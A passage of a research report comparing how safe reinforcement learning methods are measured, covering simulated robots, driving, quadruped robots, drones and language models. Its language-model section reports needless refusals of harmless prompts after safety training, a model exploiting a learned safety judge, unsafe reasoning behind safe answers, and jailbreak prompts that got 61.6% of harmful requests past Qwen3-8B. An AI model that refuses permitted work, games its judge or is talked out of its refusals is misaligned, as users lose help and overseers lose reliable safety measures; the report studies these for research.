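|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, Point Goal 1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
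| TRPO-Lagrangian, Point Goal 1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Point Goal 1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| CPO, Point Goal 1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, Point Goal 2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |

CPO was the only method within budget on average, but its worst episodes were worse than those of SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Someone who watched a few of its episodes would probably see a very safe robot. The last row, which comes from a single training run, is the extreme case. The agent earns no reward and has a cost of 455 in its worst episodes, perhaps because it stopped moving inside a hazard. If so, the cost reflects something closer to one mistake than to many separate ones.

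None of the policies in this comparison was tail-safe, and most also far exceeded the average budget they trained with. The test method may explain part of the overruns. Agents choose actions partly at random during training, but Tetteh and Fleming tested them without that randomness, so the tested policy differed slightly from the one whose cost the multiplier had controlled.

Stricter training did not bring the worst-tenth cost within budget on Point Goal. The methods tested included limiting the agent to states it predicted were recoverable, showing it how much budget remained, adjusting the cost multiplier based on recent bad episodes, and predicting the whole distribution of cost instead of its average. As each method penalized cost more strongly, return fell towards zero, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, two running tasks with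 a speed limit, several methods brought the worst-tenth cost within budget without a collapse in return. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a budget below 25.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference lies in the episodes an agent already produces. In the running tasks, safe episodes with high return were common, so training could favour them. In navigation, safe episodes earned little or were too rare. This explanation is plausible, but it describes trained agents, not the limits of the tasks. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's UCP agent, which is penalised for the amount by which each episode exceeds the cost limit, earned a high return on the similar Car Goal task while exceeding a cost of 25 in only 9% of episodes. A better algorithm might therefore also do much better in the highest-cost episodes.

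Clean episodes and average cost can disagree in the same way. In the experiments of Kanwar and colleagues, dividing the average cost by the share of episodes that were not clean gives a rough idea of how bad those episodes were:

| Agent and task | Average cost | Clean episodes | Cost per unclean episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP, Hopper Velocity | 0.43 | 72% | about 1.5 |
| SB-TRPO, Car Goal 2 | 18 | 66% | about 53 |
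| PPO with a PID multiplier, Car Goal 2 | 23 | 69% | about 74 |
| CPO, Car Goal 2 | 13 | 82% | about 72 |

CUP's average cost is very low, but more than a quarter of its episodes include a violation, typically one or two time steps above the speed limit. On Car Goal, SB-TRPO has a lower average cost than the PID agent but fewer episodes without a violation. Both rankings are correct, because the PID agent commits violations in slightly fewer episodes but stays in violation longer when it does.

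The "safe reward" that Kanwar and colleagues report counts any episode with a violation as zero, so a violation raises the score of an agent whose return is negative. On Car Push, PPO-Lagrangian earned an ordinary return of −0.20 but a safe reward of −0.13, because some of its negative episodes were counted as zero.

### Ranking agents on two scales

Even with a single measure of safety, experimenters have to compare agents on both safety and return. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost budget below every agent that meets it. When two agents meet the budget after equal amounts of training, one dominates the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure.

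Comparing methods by dominance needs no exchange rate between safety and reward, but often neither method dominates. Across all 18 Safety Gym environments, TRPO-Lagrangian kept more of PPO's return than PPO-Lagrangian did, but it also had a higher cost rate (0.265 of PPO's, against 0.245), so neither dominates. On the six environments that Ray and colleagues recommend for experiments with limited compute, TRPO-Lagrangian did dominate, with 0.565 against 0.38 on return and 0.322 against 0.323 on cost rate. The cost rates differ by only 0.001, so different runs could easily have changed that result.

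The first part of the rule penalizes agents just over the limit as harshly as the cut-off in the *CRAX* counts does. It ranks CRPO's agent on the hardest Point Circle task below a robot that never moves, although the agent exceeded the budget by only 0.3.

Another approach is to make the agents equally safe first and then compare their returns. Zhang and colleagues adjusted each method's safety threshold so that the finished agents would have similar violation rates in testing. They compared DEA-RRL with WCSAC and with the earlier Recovery RL, whose switch to the recovery policy depends on how safe the half-trained task policy is. Since every episode ended at the first violation, the test rate here is the share of episodes that failed:

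| Task | Agent | Return | Test violation rate | Training violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | WCSAC | 7.8 | 5.5% | 5,739 |
| | Recovery RL | 1.2 | 7.8% | 408 |
| | DEA-RRL | 14.1 | 3.5% | 236 |
| Car Goal 1 | WCSAC | 18.7 | 3.5% | 6,199 |
| | Recovery RL | 1.8 | 4.3% | 1,006 |
| | DEA-RRL | 15.4 | 9.1% | 786 |
| Doggo Goal 1 | WCSAC | 1.1 | 1.3% | 10,825 |
| | Recovery RL | 7.0 | 22.0% | 546 |
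| | DEA-RRL | 7.0 | 4.8% | 706 |

The matching is loose, especially on Doggo, where the highest rate is 17 times the lowest. On Car Goal, the finished WCSAC agent has higher return and is safer than the DEA-RRL agent, and DEA-RRL's advantage is confined to training. That advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, which leaves out violations from before the main training run. DEA-RRL and Recovery RL learned to recognize danger from 2 million earlier steps, taken by an unconstrained agent and by a robot acting at random.

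Choosing randomly between two policies for each episode can make failure rates match exactly. On Doggo, an unconstrained SAC agent earned a return of 17.0 and failed in 90.8% of test episodes. Using it in 3.9% of episodes and the WCSAC agent in the rest would give a failure rate of 4.8%, the same as DEA-RRL's, and an average return of about 1.7. DEA-RRL earned 7.0, so its higher return compared with WCSAC on Doggo is not just the result of a looser safety setting.

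Tetteh and Fleming look for a pair of agents with about the same return, one of which is tail-safe, and compare returns and costs from the same test episodes. This guards against counting an agent as a success when it became safe by giving up the task. They set no fixed tolerance for "about the same" because the scale of returns differs so much between tasks.

### The trade-off ratio

Some researchers combine the two scales into one number. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, studied agents that see the task reward but not the cost, and have to work out what is unsafe from 40 episodes in which a person drove the robot with a keyboard. They compared each agent with an unconstrained SAC agent by dividing the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in return:

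$$\rho = \frac{(C_{\text{SAC}} - C)\,/\,C_{\text{SAC}}}{(R_{\text{SAC}} - R)\,/\,R_{\text{SAC}}}$$

On Point Goal 1, SAC had a return of 27.47 and a cost of 49.15. Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, SafeQIL, had a return of 5.27 and a cost of 34.22. Compared with SAC, SafeQIL reduced cost by 30.4% (14.93 / 49.15) and return by 80.8% (22.20 / 27.47), so the ratio of cost reduction to return reduction was 0.38. That was the highest ratio of any method on the task, and Papadopoulos and Vouros chose SafeQIL as the best.

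A ratio of 1 is a useful benchmark that they do not discuss. A robot that never moves earns nothing on this task and, unless it starts in a hazard, has no cost, so return and cost both fall by 100%. Running the SAC agent in 70% of episodes and leaving the robot parked in the rest would match SafeQIL's cost of 34.2 with a return of about 19, more than three times SafeQIL's. Any ratio below 1 means that parking the robot in some episodes would have achieved the same reduction in average cost with a smaller loss of return.

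The ratio becomes unreliable when return hardly changes, because its denominator is then close to zero. On Car Push 2, SAC had a return of only 1.50 and a cost of 245. One version of ICRL, an older method that infers constraints from demonstrations, had a return of 1.15 and a cost of 179, for a ratio of 1.16. The standard deviation of its return over three runs was 0.49, so returns of 1.45, 1.49 and 1.55 are all within one standard deviation of the published value. With the same cost, the ratio would be about 8 at a return of 1.45 and about 40 at 1.49. At 1.55 it would be negative, even though the agent would have a higher return and a lower cost than SAC.

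A very unsafe agent can also have a high ratio. On Point Circle 2, two versions of ICRL both had a ratio of 1.06, but one had a cost of 178 and the other 34.

Using SAC as the reference is also a problem on Car Push, where its return was only 1.50. The person controlling the car by keyboard earned 7.46, about five times as much, with zero cost. Returns given as percentages of SAC's therefore compare each method with an agent that had hardly learned the task.

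Papadopoulos and Vouros also compute a cautious version of the return-to-cost ratio, which adds one standard deviation to each cost and subtracts one from each return. This reverses the ranking on Car Button 1. SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations, scores 0.68 to SafeQIL's 0.64 on the plain ratio, but 0.34 to SafeQIL's 0.39 on the cautious one. Reporting return and cost separately, with their spread, would avoid most of these problems.

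### How many training runs a comparison needs

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same task can end with very different scores if they start from different random seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their eight methods 20 times on every level 1 task, then calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval around the average final score would have been with fewer runs. Across all tasks, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

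With $n$ runs whose scores have a standard deviation $s$, the usual half-width is

$$t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where the multiplier $t_{n-1}$ is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. It is so large for small $n$ because two or three scores give a poor estimate of $s$. They can also agree by luck. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

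Safety Gym's original results used three runs per environment. The averages over 18 environments are more reliable because each combines 54 runs, but a difference between two algorithms on a single environment is weak evidence unless it is very large. The tail and demonstration experiments also mostly used three runs. In *CRAX*, ten runs narrowed the interval to about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but it stayed at around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, where some runs fail to learn a useful policy.

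Measuring rare failures takes many test episodes as well as many training runs. If an agent completes $n$ independent episodes without a violation, the 95% upper limit on its true violation rate is about $3/n$. A hundred episodes without a violation are therefore consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%. To show that a robot fails less than once in a thousand episodes, a tester would need about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

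### When to believe that return is unchanged

Papers often support a claim of "no loss in return" by showing that two averages are close or that their intervals overlap. Neither rules out a substantial loss. Suppose a safe method and an unconstrained one both average 30, and the standard deviation between runs is 3 for each. With $n$ runs per method, the 95% interval for the difference between them is

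$$\pm\; t_{2n-2} \times 3 \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

Suppose two methods both average a return of 30, with a standard deviation of 3 across training runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between their average returns is ±6.8 with three runs each, ±2.8 with ten and ±1.5 with 32. After three runs each, equal averages are therefore still consistent with a loss of more than a fifth of the return. Ruling out a loss of more than 5% takes about 32 runs of each method, even though a 10% variation between runs is fairly modest.

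A claim that a method improves safety with little loss of return needs a stated margin, such as "less than 5%", and an interval for the difference in return that stays within it. Return and safety cost should be measured on the same finished policies, because both can fluctuate during training, and the highest return and lowest cost may occur at different points. The unconstrained agent needs as much tuning as the safe one. Safety must also improve on the measure that matters for the intended use, such as violations during training or performance in the worst tenth of episodes.

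In *CRAX*, FOCOPS had almost the same return as PPO on the easiest Point Goal (37.2 against 36.6) and the easiest Point Push (64.3 against 64.5), with at most a quarter of PPO's cost. If the typical intervals for ten runs apply to both agents, the difference in return is uncertain by about 7% on Point Goal and about 42% on Point Push. The Point Goal result is therefore fairly good evidence that FOCOPS lost little or no return compared with that PPO agent, while the Point Push result is consistent with losing a third of the return.

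## Evidence from driving, physical robots and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from single robots in simulated arenas, where a hazard is often a circle that the robot can drive across. On a road or in a doorway, a crash usually also spoils the task, and a chatbot does harm through what it writes. Researchers have applied safe reinforcement learning to driving, physical robots and language models, so it is possible to check how much of the trade-off is specific to the simulated arenas.

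### Driving on recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested whether a driving agent avoids collisions and road departures better when it has an estimate of how close they are. They used SRPL, a method that earlier work had tried on simpler tasks. A second neural network takes the car's current state and predicts how many steps remain before the next collision or road departure, up to 60 steps ahead. It gives a probability for each two-step interval, and the driving policy receives these probabilities along with its sensor readings.

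The network computes its prediction from readings that the policy already has, so the prediction adds no information and can't improve the best achievable trade-off between safety and reward. Any improvement has to come from better learning.

The scenarios came from two collections of real traffic recordings, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. From each, Keswani and Bhattacharyya took 5,000 scenarios for training and 1,000 for testing, and replayed them in a simulator where the other road users react to the car. The car earned reward for progress along its route, lost some for drifting off line, and got 10 points for arriving or lost 5 for ending any other way. A collision or a departure from the road cost 2. They trained five constrained algorithms without the predictions and then with them:

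| Algorithm | Waymo return | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan return | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 76.3 → 67.8 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 56.4 → 53.0 | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 65.1 → 81.0 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 51.2 → 45.7 | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 51.9 → 82.4 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 41.6 → 48.0 | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
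| CRPO | 67.6 → 65.9 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 72.1 → 56.3 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 83.8 → 88.7 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 58.0 → 62.6 | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

On the Waymo scenarios, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O improved on all three measures. On nuPlan, only P3O did. There, PPO-Lagrangian became safer but arrived less often, the PID agent arrived more often but had twice the cost, and CRPO got worse on all three measures. CPO had a lower cost and a lower return on both datasets. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's limits on each update combine with the predictions to make it too conservative.

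They report most of the improvements as statistically significant, but their tests compare two trained agents scenario by scenario. This shows that the two agents differ, but not that the method would do better again with new training runs, and they trained from only four random seeds.

Replaying the human drivers' recorded trajectories earned a return of 106.7 at a cost of 0.16 on Waymo, and 88.7 at a cost of 0.07 on nuPlan. No agent came close on return or cost. A replay doesn't have to react to sensor readings as a policy does, so these results don't strictly show the best trade-off a policy could reach, but it seems very unlikely that the safety requirement held the agents back. On Waymo, the success and off-road rates add up to roughly 100% for every agent trained without the predictions, so leaving the road seems to have been the main way to fail. A safer policy should then also succeed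 more often, as with the lane-changing car of Chen and colleagues.

Extra caution helped on unfamiliar roads and with noisy sensors. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested the Waymo-trained CPO agents on nuPlan, the agent with predictions had a cost of 0.86 and succeeded in 83% of scenarios, while plain CPO had a cost of 2.13 and succeeded in 79%. At fairly low levels of noise in the lidar readings, plain CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10, while the cost of CPO with predictions stayed below 3. A comparison using only clean, familiar scenarios would have shown the drawbacks of the extra caution but not these benefits.

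### Two robots and a gate

In *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two four-legged robots to carry a load together through a gate 1.5 metres wide. The robots earned 1 point for each step that brought them closer to the target and 10 for arriving. They incurred a cost of 5 for each contact point that touched something and a cost of 1 when they pulled against each other.

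Two of the five methods, MAPPO and HAPPO, turned these costs into fixed penalties in the reward. The other three kept a separate limit on cost. Lei and colleagues ran each method 30 times from random starting positions in simulation, and counted an arrival only if the robots had not collided. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of runs:

| Method | Collided | Arrived | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
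| MAPPO (fixed penalties) | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| HAPPO (fixed penalties) | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Cost limit split evenly between robots | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| MACPO (cost limit) | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| New method (cost limit, split by search) | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Lei and colleagues warn that with a large penalty or a complex environment, robots may "refuse to advance toward the goal" and wander nearby. In this experiment, the robots with fixed penalties nearly always hit something instead, while the robots under a cost limit lingered in front of the gate. MACPO ties for first place if only collisions are counted.

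The new method changes how the robots share their cost limit. The robot with the larger share can explore more boldly and tends to lead, while the other learns to follow. A search procedure tries different splits during training and favours those with the best weighted combination of return and cost. The agents earned about as much return in training as those with fixed penalties, at a much lower cost. They took 18.3 seconds on average to get through, compared with 32.0 for MACPO, with failed runs counted as 35.

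A robot gains nothing by hitting a gatepost, so even the best policy without a collision constraint would probably avoid collisions. If so, MACPO's 28 failures to arrive happened because its training missed a better policy, which the new method found. Thirty runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 10%. Lei and colleagues also ran the policy on real robots, with cameras tracking their positions. The robots got through a narrower, 1.2-metre gate and a corridor with a bend, but there is no success rate for these trials.

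Roboticists have long called this kind of failure the freezing robot problem. *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) simulated a robot crossing a crowd. An existing learned policy ran out of time in 0.2% of trials with 5 pedestrians, 3.2% with 10 and 15.8% with 15. When the robot could also beep to ask people to move, with a penalty for overuse, timeouts almost disappeared. With 20 pedestrians, the beeping robot also collided half as often as the earlier one. But with 10 or 15 it collided nearly twice as often, so some of the earlier robot's waiting had been preventing collisions at those densities.

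### A drone trained without a collision penalty

In *SIGN*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to search a building for the place shown in a photograph, using only its camera and motion sensors. The drone could bump into walls without penalty during training, because they expected that enforcing safety would "greatly hinder exploration" in narrow rooms. They did not train a drone with a penalty to check this.

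Yan and colleagues instead trained a collision predictor alongside the policy, for later use in a safety filter. It estimates the chance of a collision from the proposed action and the distance to the nearest object in each of 16 directions. It predicted poorly when trained only on whether a collision happened, so they mixed in a second training signal that rises smoothly once anything comes within 0.9 metres. When the estimate exceeds 0.5, the filter slows the drone and turns it towards the clearer side, up to five times. If that isn't enough, the drone stops and rotates on the spot.

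Of 90 simulated flights among poles using the filter, 87 reached the goal without a collision. The filter corrected 12.7% of actions, and flights with more corrections tended to take longer paths. The path-efficiency score was 76.2% on the route with the most corrections (23.9%), compared with 96.9% on the route with the fewest. That score counts a failed flight as zero, and one of the ten flights on the most-corrected route failed, so the successful ones averaged about 85%. Some of the extra distance was unavoidable because the drone had to fly around poles.

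These flights did not test the trained policy with the filter, which is the combination that matters most. Instead, a simple controller that knew where the goal was steered the drone. With the filter off and no penalty for collisions, the policy found the photographed place in 86.3% of trials in its main simulator. Yan and colleagues also flew the policy and the filter together on a real drone, but they show example flights instead of a success rate. It is therefore unclear how often a policy that never learned to avoid walls keeps triggering its filter, as some of the unfiltered agents in the earlier experiments did.

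### The same constraint for chatbots

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can also be the agent in reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the reward is a score for the response. Developers usually base the score on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer.

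A rater who gives a single preference between two language model responses has to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, a model asked how to become a serial killer can give a thorough answer or refuse. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that the thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness. The raters also marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness ranking and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness ranking and the safety marks. $C$ is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

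They would have liked to require $C \le 0$ for every response, but found this too hard to enforce and settled for an average. For prompts $x$ and responses $y$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)] + m \le 0$$

where $m$ is a safety margin that the designer chooses. This is the constrained problem from the start of the report, and a Lagrange multiplier solves it in the same way. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of such ratings, names the algorithm as PPO-Lagrangian, the one that Ray and colleagues ran on Safety Gym.

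Here too, the average hides rare failures, and more easily because cost can be negative. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4. This meets the limit with any margin up to 0.4, because the nine mild responses offset the harmful one. Later methods address this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text, which makes it more like a safety filter.

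Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of their method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and human raters found the result more helpful and less harmful than the original. The method also balanced the two goals better than a fixed penalty weight did. Alpaca had not been trained with RLHF, so it was probably far from the best it could do on either measure, and improving on both is only weak evidence about the trade-off at the frontier.

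### The "safety tax"

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects this ability. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary chatbot, on 1,000 harmful questions with two sets of safe responses. The SafeChain responses contained long reasoning, while the DirectRefusal responses contained a short fixed thought followed by a refusal.

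| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The most effective safety training lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training.

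The numbers resemble those for a constrained robot, but the cause can't be the same. In Safety Gym, the hazards lie between the robot and its goal, whereas these tests measure accuracy and harm on separate sets of prompts. A model that answered the science questions as before and refused the harmful requests would keep its 63.4% accuracy and give no harmful answers. The best safe policy therefore loses no accuracy on these tests, as long as it can tell a geometry problem from a request for a weapon. The whole loss occurs because training didn't reach that policy.

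The training was also plain imitation, with no reward, cost or multiplier, so an overshooting multiplier can't have caused the damage to reasoning. A model that copies 1,000 short thoughts may simply learn to think briefly about everything. Results from a second reasoning model, LIMO-32B, support the idea that the damage is separate from any gain in safety. After SafeChain training, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers did not improve, going from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, distilled by DeepSeek, lost only one point with the same data. Huang and colleagues guessed that this was because a closely related model had written the SafeChain responses.

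### Attempts to remove the loss

Several studies in 2026 followed up on that guess. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the loss on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, whose average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after DirectRefusal. They then had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and 96.3% of responses were safe, compared with 99.5% for the original examples. Because the content and order of training were nearly the same in both cases, wording alone explained about three quarters of the loss. Ten examples were enough to trigger refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests.

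*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed examples altogether. A frozen copy of the model, given an added safety instruction, acts as the teacher. The model being trained responds without the instruction, and training moves its word choices towards those the teacher would have made at the same point. Almost nothing changes where the two already agree. They disagree mostly in the first ten or so tokens (words or pieces of words), where a response opens with "Sure" or "Here" or turns into a refusal.

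| Model | Harmful responses | Reasoning accuracy | Refusals of harmless prompts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% → 15.4% | 51.7% → 48.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% → 3.9% | 71.4% → 72.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% → 1.9% | 84.0% → 86.6% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% → 32.3% | 61.2% → 60.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% → 8.8% | 73.0% → 71.8% | 4.1% |

Training barely changed reasoning accuracy, except in the smallest model. Some of the performance loss took the form of needless refusals. Before training, none of the five models refused more than 1.7% of harmless prompts. Afterward, Qwen3-1.7B, whose reasoning score went up, refused a fifth of the prompts in one harmless set where it had refused none.

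The low averages also understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Fu and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B with a collection of human-written prompts designed to get round its refusals. Only 0.7% of attempts succeeded, but 61.6% of the 159 harmful requests got through with at least one of the prompts.

The most direct attack on the loss is that of Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. They train on safety and reasoning problems together, with rewards for both, and compute a separate update direction for each, $g_s$ and $g_r$. If the safety update would undo some of the reasoning update, they remove the conflicting part:

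$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if the reasoning direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (−3, 4), the corrected safety direction is (0, 4). This reverses the priorities of CPO's recovery step, since the update improves safety only in ways that don't conflict with reasoning. Reasoning is fully protected only for very small steps, and Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining loss is bounded by a sum that grows with the square of the step size.

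Both models became much safer, while average reasoning accuracy went from 65.5% to 64.8% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4% to 73.8% on one twice that size. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one of the two coding tests, partly offset in the average by small gains on other tests. Without the projection step, it scored 32.5% on that coding test and 90.6% instead of 93.1% on a mathematics test, so the projection helped by only a couple of points.

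Sun and colleagues also measured needless refusals, using three tests made up of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of these prompts before safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the refusal rate to 22.3%, but the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. These two training settings look much more like points on a real trade-off frontier than the reasoning scores do, because a model can't easily refuse harmful prompts while answering harmless ones that resemble them.

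Researchers disagree on whether to treat the loss as inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and notes that every remedy so far had left a slight drawback. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that some loss is unavoidable. For reasoning accuracy, the 2026 experiments support the view in *EvalSafetyGap*.

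### Refusal, and who decides what is harmful

A language model that refuses to answer, like a robot that stands still, earns a perfect score if the test counts only harm. Dai and colleagues point out that such a model is safe but useless. Tests of needless refusal therefore serve the same purpose as the "neither" column for the robots at the gate.

A robot parked in front of a gate has failed its task, but a language model that refuses a truly harmful request, such as one from a would-be killer, has done what its developer wants. In Safe RLHF that refusal still lowers the reward, because the raters scored helpfulness without regard to harm. Some of the lost reward is therefore an intended result of training, and a fall in average helpfulness can't show how much. Accuracy on mathematics questions is a better test of whether training has damaged the model, because training isn't meant to lower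 it.

The larger difference is in the cost signal. A simulator can detect exactly whether a robot touched a pillar. No equivalent sensor exists for harmful text, so a learned model judges it in both training and testing. In tests by Huang and colleagues, one question asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and a correct answer counted as harmful. Results also vary with the judge and the question set. After one form of safety training in experiments by Xie and colleagues, one judge rated 98.4% of a model's responses safe across three tests, while another judge rated 40.0% of its responses harmful on a fourth test.

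A model trained against a learned judge may also find responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Sun and colleagues argue that a single safety score makes this more likely, so their judge scores four qualities separately, including whether the reasoning and the answer agree. A judge that reads only final answers also misses harmful reasoning. In *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), a model's final answers were unsafe in 53.4% of cases before safety training, but its written reasoning was unsafe in 77.3%. Training aimed at both reduced these rates to 1.3% and 8.0%.
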